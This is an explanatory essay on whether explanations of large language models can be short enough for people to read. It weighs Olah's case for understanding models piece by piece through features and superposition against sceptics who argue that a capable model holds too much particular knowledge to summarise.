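# Can explanations of large AI models be short enough for people to understand?

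## What a compact explanation of a language model would be

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. Its predictions depend on billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set the strength of the connections in an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that loosely resembles the brain. Developers start with random weights and have the network guess the next word trillions of times. After each guess, another algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares these developers to gardeners who watch a tomato plant grow without learning how it works.

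Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how AI models work. One of its open questions is whether a true explanation of a model with a trillion weights can be short enough for a person to read, or whether it must be about as large as the model. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as an explanation and what counts as short.

### The numbers inside a model

Training sets a model's weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they change with each new text. Anyone who has the model's files can read all the weights and activations. Neuroscientists have no such access to a brain. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, an interview with Mounk, the computer scientist David Bau says that it can take five years to look at a handful of neurons in a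 mouse, but only a few minutes to look at billions of signals in a network. Yet the complete set of numbers explains very little. Someone with a printout of them all could work out how the model would respond to a new prompt only by doing the model's arithmetic.

Bau uses "representation" to mean the pattern of activations that an input produces inside the network. Each activation is a number, so the pattern can be treated as a position. Two numbers locate a point on a map, and three locate a point in a room. A large model produces thousands of numbers at each step, which locate a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, where distances and directions follow the same formulas as in a room. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an example with three neurons, which are small computing units in the network. A researcher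 gives the model many texts about cats, averages the activations, and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. The direction from zero to that point might serve as the model's direction for cats.

A feature is a piece of a representation that researchers propose as a unit they can understand by itself, usually a direction in the space of neuron activations. Single neurons seemed the natural units at first, but one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) defines as representing more features than there are neurons by using overlapping directions.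 Suppose neurons 1 and 2 together stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". Three neurons have only three pairs, so this gains nothing, but a thousand neurons have almost half a million. However, a cat on a chair activates all three neurons, and so does a cat with some bread, so the scheme works only if few features are active at once.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) exploits that condition. It is a small second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a sentence about a cat on a chair, it might give two parts "cat", one part "chair" and a remainder, called the reconstruction error, that fits nothing in the dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer model, and Anthropic's announcement of the paper reports more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons.

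Superposition is a hypothesis, and as of late 2026 it is disputed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for it, and that most single neurons in modern models are understandable. His co-workers at the company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons have concise descriptions. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Features are therefore proposed units, and the actual units may turn out to be neurons.

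A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Suppose a text mentions Harry Potter once and later reaches the word "Harry" again. One part of the model can attach to each word a record of the word before it, so "Potter" carries the record "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, a later part can use that record to locate "Potter" and raise its probability as the next word. Those two parts and the link between them make up a circuit for continuing repeated phrases.

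### Four sizes

A "compact" explanation of a language model can mean one that is short, easy to find, easy to check, or easy to use for predicting what the model will do. People who disagree about whether compact explanations exist often mean different things by the word.

A small network that learned modular addition shows that a short explanation can be hard to find and laborious to use. Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, in which nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites the case because the network did not add as a person would. It had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treats each number as an angle and adds two numbers by turning through one angle and then the other. The explanation fits in a paragraph of trigonometry, but finding it was hard, and researchers understood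 the method only in retrospect. Checking the answers is easy, because a clock with 100 hours allows only 10,000 sums and a computer can run the network on every one. Following the explanation by hand is laborious, because it requires working out sines and cosines to get a result that a child can read off a clock face.

Unlike in this example, nobody can test an explanation of a language model on every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 possible ten-word prompts. Confidence in the explanation therefore has to come from testing a sample of inputs or from an argument about the model's mechanism.

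### Faithful to what?

The clock network also shows that an explanation can give the right answers without describing how the model reaches them. "It adds the hours and drops the full turns" predicts every correct output but doesn't mention the angles. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness is how closely an explanation's outputs match the model's. Explanatory faithfulness also includes how closely its intermediate steps match the model's intermediate activations, layer by layer. Both are relative to a stated range of inputs. An explanation of the clock network that holds on all 10,000 sums is about as good as it can be, but an explanation of a language model that holds on ordinary English may fail on computer code.

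The difference matters when the network makes mistakes. The clock-face account predicts the right answer every time, so it doesn't help with the sums the network gets wrong. An account of the angles might predict which sums those are.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output or behaviour, such as why the model wrote "Potter" at a particular point. A global explanation covers the whole model. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding a network, which is to know its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs requires something close to a global explanation, while a local one is often enough for other practical goals. Much of the disagreement about feasibility arises because some people want the first kind of understanding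 and others want the second.

### Counting in bits

Comparing the length of an explanation with the size of a model requires a common unit. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) defines the description length of an explanation as the number of bits needed to transmit it. The sender and receiver must first agree on a code, and the length depends on which code they use.

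Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, removes most of that dependence. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can print them, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. Changing the programming language changes the length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) extends this result to the two-part codes described below. However, no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Any program that produces the object gives an upper limit, but a shorter one may exist. The measure also ignores running time, so a very short program might need centuries to produce its output.

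A two-part code splits a message into a rule and whatever the rule leaves over:

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model)

L stands for length in bits, and "model" here means any hypothesis about the data. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the past tenses of a list of English verbs that he already has. She can send the rule "add -ed" and then list the exceptions, using, say, 40 bits for each. She could also add a second rule, that verbs in -ing and -ink change the i to an a. Suppose this rule takes 60 bits to state. It gives the right past tense for ring, sing, spring, drink, shrink, sink and stink, which saves 280 bits. It also gives the wrong one for blink, link and wink, which now need their own entries, adding 120 bits. Bring and think are exceptions with or without the second rule. The message becomes 100 bits shorter overall, so Alice should include the rule. She should leave out a 60-bit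 rule that fixed only one verb, because it would save only 40 bits.

The code therefore trades simplicity against error. All the bits are in the second term if there are no rules, and in the first if a "rule" lists every verb. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total. When a hypothesis gives probabilities instead of definite answers, the second term is the total surprise of the outcomes, measured in bits. An outcome given a probability of one in eight adds three bits, and an outcome given certainty adds none. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) states the condition for neural networks in the same terms: parameters that take more bits to describe must reduce the bits needed for the data by correspondingly more.

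Gauderis and colleagues apply the formula to interpretability. The language model's behaviour is the data, and the explanation is the hypothesis. L(model) is then the complexity of the explanation, and the second term measures how much correction the explanation needs to match the language model. Unlike Alice in her usual scientific work, researchers have complete, noise-free access to what they are explaining. Gauderis and colleagues therefore fix how much error is acceptable and look for the simplest explanation within that limit, rather than trading the two terms freely. They also concede that a concise description can still be hard for a human to interpret, and that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power.

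The length of an explanation is better measured in bits than by counting its parts. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle store an entire body of text as a string of digits in a single weight. A circuit of five components may therefore be a short explanation or an enormous one, depending on how many bits it takes to describe each component. It also matters what the bits describe. Sparse autoencoders are designed to produce short descriptions of activations, while the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) is designed to produce short descriptions of the weights that matter for each input. According to that paper, the real goal is a short description of the computation, and the measure it uses is only a stand-in for that.

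### What one person can read

Reading speed limits how long an explanation a person can get through. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, 8 hours a day, 250 days a year, reads 30 million words a year. At about six bytes per English word (five letters and a space), that is roughly 180 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each is a terabyte, which would take the same person more than 5,500 years to read.

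The assumed speed is a little high. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated an average of 238 words a minute for silent reading of English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. Within that range, reading the terabyte would take about 4,600 to 7,900 years. These speeds are for reading a text once. For reading to memorise a text, Brysbaert quotes an older estimate of 138 words a minute.

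A byte of English prose holds much less than a byte of information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the content of English at about one bit per character, because each letter is easy to guess from the ones before it, whereas a computer file normally uses eight bits per character. If the terabyte could not be compressed any further, writing it in ordinary English would make it eight times as long, and it would take about 44,000 years to read. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour in general is slower still, at about 10 bits a second, though *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the figure is contested. At that rate, getting through the terabyte would take over 110,000 years.

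The choice among these figures hardly matters, since a person reading full-time for forty years would get through 7.2 gigabytes of text, less than one percent of the terabyte. A thousand readers could divide the work and finish in under six years. But none of them would have read all of it, so dividing the work helps only if each part makes sense without most of the others.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that people could understand a large model only in semi-independent pieces, which interact so little that a person can study each one and then a few of the connections. Sceptics hold that a capable model contains too much particular knowledge for any summary short enough for a person to understand. Theorists have tried to prove how short a faithful explanation can be. Other researchers would judge an explanation by what it establishes about the model, such as a guarantee about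 its errors. Some would settle for partial explanations or leave most of the reading to machines.

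## The case that a large model can be understood piece by piece

The argument for semi-independent pieces comes from Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), an informal note that compares explaining a neural network to reverse-engineering a computer program. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to recover a network's internal steps. The note begins with the problem that a network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to look at them all, which any such attempt has to get around.

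### Too many states to survey

A picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, can take about 10^30 forms, and every extra pixel doubles the number. This growth is usually called the curse of dimensionality. People normally discuss it as a problem for learning, since a system has to learn a rule that covers an enormous number of cases from comparatively few examples. Olah points out that it is also a problem for anyone who wants to understand the rule afterwards, because going through the cases one by one would take exponential time.

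Researchers can avoid the problem by studying tiny networks with very few inputs, or by studying a large network close to a single input, for example by asking which pixels of one photograph most affect the label it gets. Neither approach explains how a large network behaves in general. Olah was once committed to a third approach, ignoring unrealistic inputs, but came to think that it doesn't help enough. It excludes most inputs, since nearly all grids of pixels look like static and nearly all strings of words are gibberish, but the realistic inputs are still too numerous to survey. Almost any object could enter a photograph from any side without making it unrealistic, and each of those possibilities adds a dimension.

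In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* restated the argument for a model's internal states. The space of possible activations also grows exponentially with the size of the model, and the researchers saw no way to "understand, search or enumerate such a space" unless it divides into independent components that people can understand one at a time. They qualified this with the word "currently", which leaves open the possibility of another way.

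### Programs and their variables

Programmers also face more possible inputs than they can test, but they can often understand a program by reading its code. Someone who reads the ten lines of a sorting program can tell what it will do with every possible list, and the code doesn't get longer when the lists do. Olah argues that a network's weights, like that code, are a finite description of what it does. In his analogy, the weights correspond to a compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory.

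To understand a line of code such as Olah's example, y = x + 5, a reader has to know what x and y stand for. Reverse engineers usually don't have the variables' names, and may not even know where one variable ends and the next begins. They have to work out from a long row of bits that, for example, 32 of them hold a price and another 8 hold a letter. They can then study the price without considering every combination of the other bits. A neural network's weights are like the "+ 5" in the example. Each weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so people can understand it only if they know what both activations represent. Researchers can describe some very simple networks entirely in terms of inputs and outputs. For other networks, Olah concludes that people have to divide the activations into pieces they can understand independently.

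In the recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) described a neuron that responds to cars in a vision model called InceptionV1. By themselves, the weights leading into it are grids of numbers. Once researchers know that some of the weights come from a neuron that detects windows and others from one that detects wheels, they can tell from the grids that the car neuron responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. His team also tested its account of a group of curve-detecting neurons by rewriting the whole circuit from scratch.

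Olah thinks that variables make it possible to understand a program, while dividing it into functions and files makes this easier. Programmers might expect functions and files to matter more, but he would rather read a program written as one giant function than one whose memory had no coherent divisions. He also thinks that features provide the finest modularity, because each weight then connects two features and a person can consider it separately.

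Taken literally, that is an explanation with one statement per weight, which for a trillion weights is far too long for anyone to read. Olah warns in his note that people often want a short explanation from interpretability, and that they should expect the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. In the talk he guessed that any interesting network would be harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and called the task "merely very hard". If his argument is right, the length of an explanation grows with the number of parts instead of the number of combinations, which makes it vastly shorter but can still leave it very long.

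The explanation of a model can be shorter if the model repeats the same structure. InceptionV1 has curve detectors for several orientations, and the weights that build them rotate along with the curves, so one description covers them all. Olah thinks patterns like this could make models much simpler to explain, though his examples come from vision models.

### What "semi-independent" has to mean

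A model with only 300 features, each either on or off, would have about 2 × 10^90 possible states. If each feature had the same effect regardless of which others were on, 300 descriptions would cover all of those states. Someone could read 300 descriptions of 20 words each in under half an hour.

But features in a language model affect each other. In a film review, "good" suggests that the writer liked the film and "not" suggests very little, while "not good" suggests that the writer disliked it. Separate descriptions of the two words can't give that result, so the explanation needs an entry for the pair, and it may need entries for larger sets. The reading times below assume 20 words per entry and the full-time reader from the previous section, who reads 30 million words a year.

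| Entries for | Number of entries | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature | 300 | 24 minutes |
| Every pair | 44,850 | 60 hours |
| Every set of three | 4,455,100 | 3 years |
| Every set of four | 330,791,175 | 220 years |

The saving over 10^90 states in the last row is still huge, but it no longer helps a human reader. A real model can also have far more than 300 features. Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic, the company he runs, found more than 30 million in one medium-sized model. Even a million features would form about 500 billion pairs, which would take over 300,000 years to read about. So in a large model, limiting interactions to pairs is not enough, and each feature must also interact with only a handful of others. If each of the million features had ten partners, there would be 5 million pairs, and a determined person could read the whole explanation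 in about four years.

Even very weak interactions between features can add up. Suppose each of the 44,850 pairs changes the model's score for some next word by 0.001. If the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel and leave a total of around 0.2. If they all go the same way, the total is about 45. So features should be called semi-independent only if the ignored interactions are small in total, as well as individually.

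A local explanation, which covers a single input, is far shorter than a global one because it only has to include combinations of features that are on. If only 10 of the 300 features are on, only 45 pairs and 120 sets of three can matter.

The number of interactions also depends on which variables the explanation uses. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of its 300 features are on. Switching any feature always reverses the answer, but the direction depends on the other 299, so a table of interactions would have to include sets of up to 300 features. Yet the rule takes one line to state. A person can apply it by going through the features one at a time and keeping a running note of "odd" or "even", so that each step involves only the note and one feature. The pieces of an explanation therefore have to include the model's intermediate results, because a computation that looks entangled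 from its inputs and outputs may be simple once someone finds the right intermediate variable.

### Superposition

Single neurons would be the most convenient variables, because the model's files already list them. Olah gives a reason they might work. Processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to store one thing per byte. Similarly, many layers of a network apply a simple function to each neuron separately, which encourages training to put one feature in each neuron. But researchers found many neurons that respond to unrelated things.

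If superposition is the reason, the variables are overlapping directions, and nothing in the model's files marks which ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that a decomposition is useless to people who cannot access it. They also showed that overlap can arise on its own in very small networks. They made up five features of differing importance and trained a network to compress them into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were on most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others, but when the features were rare, it stored all five in overlapping directions. The researchers knew the right answer because they had invented the features. They thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks, where nobody has a list of the features.

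A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a space with many dimensions has room for a vast number that are nearly at right angles. Let an overlap of 0 mean perpendicular and 1 mean identical. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use a standard formula for the least overlap that n directions in d dimensions can have. However they are arranged, some pair must overlap by at least

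√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For a million directions in 10,000 dimensions, this is about 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of more than 89 degrees. Adding more directions hardly raises the limit, which never exceeds 1/√d.

The overlaps between features add noise to the reading of any one feature. If a hundred other features are on at full strength, and each overlaps with it by 0.01, randomly positive or negative, the total error is about 0.1. That is tolerable when the feature's true value is 1. With 10,000 others on, the error is about 1, as large as the signal.

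Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to illustrate why only a few features can be active at once. They store red, green and blue as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so equal amounts of all three cancel out. A salmon with full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue therefore lands on the same point as a dark red with one-third red and no green or blue. Someone who sees only the point can't tell which colour it stands for. If a colour may contain at most two of the three primaries, the salmon is ruled out and the point must stand for dark red. However, the scheme then can't represent salmon or white.

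The researchers also prove how far such a scheme can go. They represent the active features by a list x of ones and zeros, and the feature directions by a matrix W, and try to recover the list with

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here Wx gives the activations, and multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far they point along each feature's direction. Adding a negative b subtracts a little from each measurement to remove the noise, and ReLU sets any negative result to zero. If the directions are well chosen, this method very probably identifies the active features as long as there are at most on the order of d/log n of them. For d = 10,000 dimensions and n = 1 million features, that is roughly 700, up to a constant factor. The method is guaranteed to work for every possible set of active features only if the set has at most on the order of √d features, or about 100.

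The problem is harder for sparse autoencoders, because the theorem assumes that the directions W are known. Researchers who study a language model have only the activations, and must find both the directions and the features that are on. Anthropic notes that even with known directions, the task is to recover a long list of numbers from a shorter one, which is possible only because almost every number on the long list is zero. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Anthropic chose the sparse autoencoder partly because a more powerful method might find features that the language model, with its simple layers, could not use.

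Whether all this applies to a given layer of a real model has to be tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its diagram of superposition as a conceptual map rather than a theorem about every layer of every model.

In his 2023 talk, Olah was more worried about superposition than about the size of models. He would like researchers to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation, which would require knowing every feature that could take part. A single unlisted feature that is active once in ten million words could produce an exception. Amodei writes that superposition delayed progress until Anthropic and others turned to sparse autoencoders.

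Anthropic also tried to train models without superposition, but gave up. The neurons still responded to mixtures of features, and a model with one neuron can illustrate why. In this example, each text contains one of four equally common features, each always followed by its own word, and the neuron can only be on or off. If the neuron turns on for only the first feature, the model predicts that word perfectly but otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three words, for an average surprise of 1.19 bits. If it turns on for two features, the model always splits its prediction between two words, for a surprise of 1 bit. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. If Cammarata and his co-workers are right that most neurons are understandable after all, the obstacle is much smaller than it looked in 2023, and researchers already have most of the list they need.

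### Explanatory Optimism

Olah's conclusion requires pieces that are both independent and understandable, which are different properties. He prefers to define features as whatever independent units a representation divides into, because a definition in terms of human concepts would exclude features that humans don't understand. Under his definition, a model could divide neatly into a million features, half of which made no sense to anyone.

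In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the assumption that humans can understand certain intelligent systems the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything that is important for such a system's behaviour. In its weak form, they can understand most of its important behaviour. The principle covers systems that have learned general structure, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call implicit explanatory knowledge, and that belong to some "explanatory complexity class". They leave defining that class and finding a way to measure "most" to future work.

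The principle would fail if models depended heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which a model uses but no human could grasp, even with great effort and a good teacher. But an unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien. Some neurons in vision models puzzled Olah's team at first, then turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, a pattern common at the edges of objects, such as where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. This one case is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining puzzles will turn out the same way.

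Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that the whole field depends on the weak form of Explanatory Optimism, because if models aren't understandable, no technique will explain them. They acknowledge that they offer no arguments for its truth. Even the strong form doesn't require a short explanation, since it allows humans sufficient time, memory devices and other tools. An explanation made up of a trillion simple facts would satisfy it, so someone could accept Explanatory Optimism completely and still doubt that anybody will ever read the explanation.

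### Compressive refinement

Gauderis and colleagues look for a model's pieces by looking for shorter descriptions of the model. They treat it as a diagram of boxes, which do the computing, and wires, which carry results between them. The length of a description is the number of bits needed for the diagram plus the number needed for the contents of the boxes. A compressive refinement is a new diagram that behaves the same way as the original, within a chosen tolerance, and takes no more bits to describe.

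Their worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and gives scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each element (a box or a wire).

| Diagram | Elements | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts, entangled | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Animal and colour parts, separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

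In the entangled diagram, the part that identifies colours has its own inputs but also receives an intermediate result from the animal side. The refinement cuts that connection, which removes one element and eight weights and saves 80 bits. A reader can now study the colour part without thinking about the animals.

The final description is only 17 percent shorter than the single-box description, and the difference depends on how many bits are counted for each element. If each element counted for more than 75 bits, the single box would be the shortest of the three descriptions. Cutting the wire, however, saves bits whatever number is used. Gauderis and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration and attach little importance to the constants. They also already knew which wire to cut, which researchers would have to discover in a real model.

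A shorter diagram can be harder to understand, for example if it replaces many plain boxes with a few obscure ones. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a parsimony criterion, under which a new diagram is a better explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the explanation of its parts in human terms. One way to meet the criterion is to choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts people find easier. If the code ranks the parts correctly, every compressive refinement meets the criterion.

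Such a code builds in a belief in Explanatory Optimism, but the theorems hold even if that belief is false. If a model has no simpler parts, it has no successful refinement under that code either, and Gauderis and colleagues regard this as a useful sign. In practice the sign would be hard to interpret, because researchers who find no refinement can't easily tell whether none exists or they searched badly.

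### Needing pieces and having them

Olah's argument gives good reason to think that people need a decomposition to understand a whole model, but this need doesn't show that a decomposition exists.

The comparison with software doesn't help because the reason programs have variables doesn't apply to networks. People use variables in programs because they and their colleagues have to read the code, and a compiled program keeps traces of that structure. Olah said in his talk that a network never had any source code, and Amodei writes that nothing about the way models learn is optimised to make them legible to humans.

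Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem about compositional sparsity, which covers every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. Any such function breaks down into steps that each depend on a small, fixed number of variables, and the number of steps grows only polynomially, which is far slower than exponentially. The running note of "odd" or "even" is one such breakdown, but so is the network's own arithmetic, which adds and multiplies two numbers at a time. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that there are fewer steps than weights, or that the steps mean anything to a person.

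Defenders of decomposition therefore have to appeal to evidence, some of which concerns sparsity. Most things a text could be about are absent from any given passage. Olah mentions that many language models have information about him, though he guesses that he comes up once in a hundred million tokens (words or parts of words) or less. This rarity makes it possible to recover features from superposition, and it should also limit how much the features interact. If two unrelated features are each active in one passage in 10,000, they coincide in about one in 100 million, so the model has few chances during training to learn anything special about the pair. This reasoning is weaker for related features, which often occur together.

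Defenders also point out that the same features recur in different models, which would be surprising if the method had invented them. Olah reports that every vision model his team examined had curve detectors. Anthropic compared two one-layer language models that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers matched each feature in one model to the feature in the other that was active on the most similar text. The median correlation was 0.72 for matched features, compared with 0.46 for matched neurons. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, the correlation was 0.91.

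This is decent evidence that the features aren't accidents of a single training run. But the two models had the same design and learned from the same text, so the features may partly reflect the text. Anthropic took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description. Researchers have since tested that question more directly. The correlations also measure when features are active, which has little bearing on how they interact. Two models could have all the same features and still combine them in different and very complicated ways.

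## The case that a capable model knows too much to be summarised

Even if a model divides into neat pieces, there may be far too many of them to describe. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued that this is likely for any system with broad abilities, because most of what it must learn comes from a world that has no short description. They wrote mainly for neuroscientists, and their examples were networks that recognised images or played Go, but sceptics now make much the same argument about language models.

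### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but according to Lillicrap and Kording, a player needs only three rules to be unbeatable. Nobody knows a short set of rules for judging a position in Go. People have long tried to teach the game in books, but someone who masters any short list of rules still has much to learn. Lillicrap and Kording call the rules of good play heavy-tailed, meaning that much of the information is in the many rules beyond the most useful few.

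They also point to the number of possible Go games. A game of 800 moves with 100 options at each move can go in 10^1600 ways, so advice that rules out half of them barely helps. This number proves little by itself, because a short rule can cover a huge number of games. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of a million, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The number of possible games is astronomical, but a player needs only one rule, which is to leave a multiple of four whenever possible. The stronger evidence is that people have studied Go for centuries without finding such a rule.

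In one sense, even perfect play at Go has a short description. A program that follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks the best move would fit on a page, but it would never finish running. Lillicrap and Kording's claim is about judging a position at once, as a trained network does.

Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as an example of knowledge that doesn't compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. Hardly any of these facts follow from anything else, so both people and networks have to learn them one by one. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of objects, and suggest that people may know megabytes about each, and certainly more than a few bytes.

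At a megabyte of text per category, the total is 30 gigabytes, which would take the full-time reader from the earlier sections about 170 years to read. At 100 bytes per category, roughly one sentence, the total is 3 megabytes, or four days' reading. The argument holds only if the true figure is nearer the top of this range, and Lillicrap and Kording don't show that it is.

### Understanding the recipe instead

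Lillicrap and Kording would rather study how a network is built and trained. A few screens of code can define an image-recognition network, but training sets millions of weights. The code specifies the architecture (how the parts connect), the objective (the score that training is meant to improve) and the learning rule (how each error changes the weights). People can write all of these as short equations, teach them to students and use them to build other systems. Someone with only the trained weights can do little with them beyond the task the network already performs. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists also ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

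This kind of understanding leaves out a lot that people want to know about a language model. The recipe explains why a network can learn to recognise balloons, but not how it will classify a particular picture. Two models with the same code will give different answers if they are trained on different texts. To predict those answers from the recipe, someone would also need the training text, which is far too long to read, and would have to repeat the training.

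Physicists can predict much of what a gas will do from its temperature and pressure, without tracking every molecule. Lillicrap and Kording think that brains doing complicated tasks can't be summarised this way. Gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, so an average leaves out nothing important, but each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. Similarly, if everything a language model had stored about Paris were swapped with everything it had stored about Peru, averages over the whole model might look the same, but it would give wrong answers about both places.

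Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough mid-level description can be useful for tasks such as predicting eye movements, but they deny that it could do what the brain does in areas where the world has no compact description. They also allow that someone may eventually find a language for describing trained networks. Their test for such a language is whether people can use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. Researchers could instead look for a proof that no such understanding is possible, and some theorists have since tried to find one.

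### A terabyte and a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply a similar argument to current models. They think interpretability researchers want two incompatible things: a highly detailed description of a huge model and one short enough for a person to hold in mind. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could explain its behaviour in less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model might never have needed to be so complex, and developers might be able to make it vastly smaller.

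They quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed programs that detect pedestrians in images. Hinton said that if there were any simple rules for doing this, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

A paragraph is a very low limit. It holds about a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte, and a person can read several gigabytes in a working life. Olah expects an explanation to be harder to produce than an account of the Linux kernel, so he would agree that it won't fit in a paragraph. Hinton's remark also assumes that people would have found simple rules if any existed. But such rules might exist and be hard to find, as the clock network's short method of adding was. Arithmetic is much tidier than the appearance of pedestrians, though, so Hinton may well be right about pedestrians.

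Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is harder to answer. They argue that reducing a model to its core features loses the unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right decision. Much of the model's complexity exists to handle those cases, and they are often where the risks are. The two-part code has this problem, which is why Alice left out a rule that fixed only one verb. If researchers score an explanation by its average error, an exception that comes up once in ten million words is almost never worth including, even if it is the phrase that makes a model reveal a password. Researchers could give dangerous exceptions extra weight, but they would first have to know what those exceptions are.

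### How long the tail is

A theory about why larger models make better predictions can be used to estimate how many such pieces there are. A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts the next word, on average. As models grow, the loss follows a power law, falling by about the same percentage each time the number of weights doubles. But particular abilities can appear quite suddenly.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for both in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. In their theory, a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. Larger models also learn quanta that are used less often. Each new quantum produces a small jump in performance, and thousands of these jumps average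 out to a smooth curve.

They assume that the frequencies also follow a power law, so that the quantum in position k on the list is useful in a share of cases proportional to

k^−(a+1)

A model that has learned the first n quanta still does badly wherever it needs a later one. Adding up the frequencies of all the later ones gives an avoidable loss roughly proportional to

n^−a

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, *n* is proportional to the size of the model, and researchers can estimate *a* from the curve of loss against size.

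Explaining a model by describing its quanta, starting with the most common, would run into the same tail. Halving the unexplained part would take 2^(1/a) times as many descriptions, which is 2^10, or 1,024, if a is 0.1. Suppose the first 1,024 quanta remove half of the avoidable loss and each takes 20 words to describe. The full-time reader would finish those descriptions in about 80 minutes. Removing three quarters of the loss would take about a million quanta and eight months of reading, and removing seven eighths would take about a billion quanta and more than 700 years.

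Michaud and colleagues measured the exponent on Pythia, a family of language models, using seven models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights (not counting those that convert words to and from numbers). They left out the largest, which didn't fit the curve, and the other six gave an exponent of 0.083. An earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.076.

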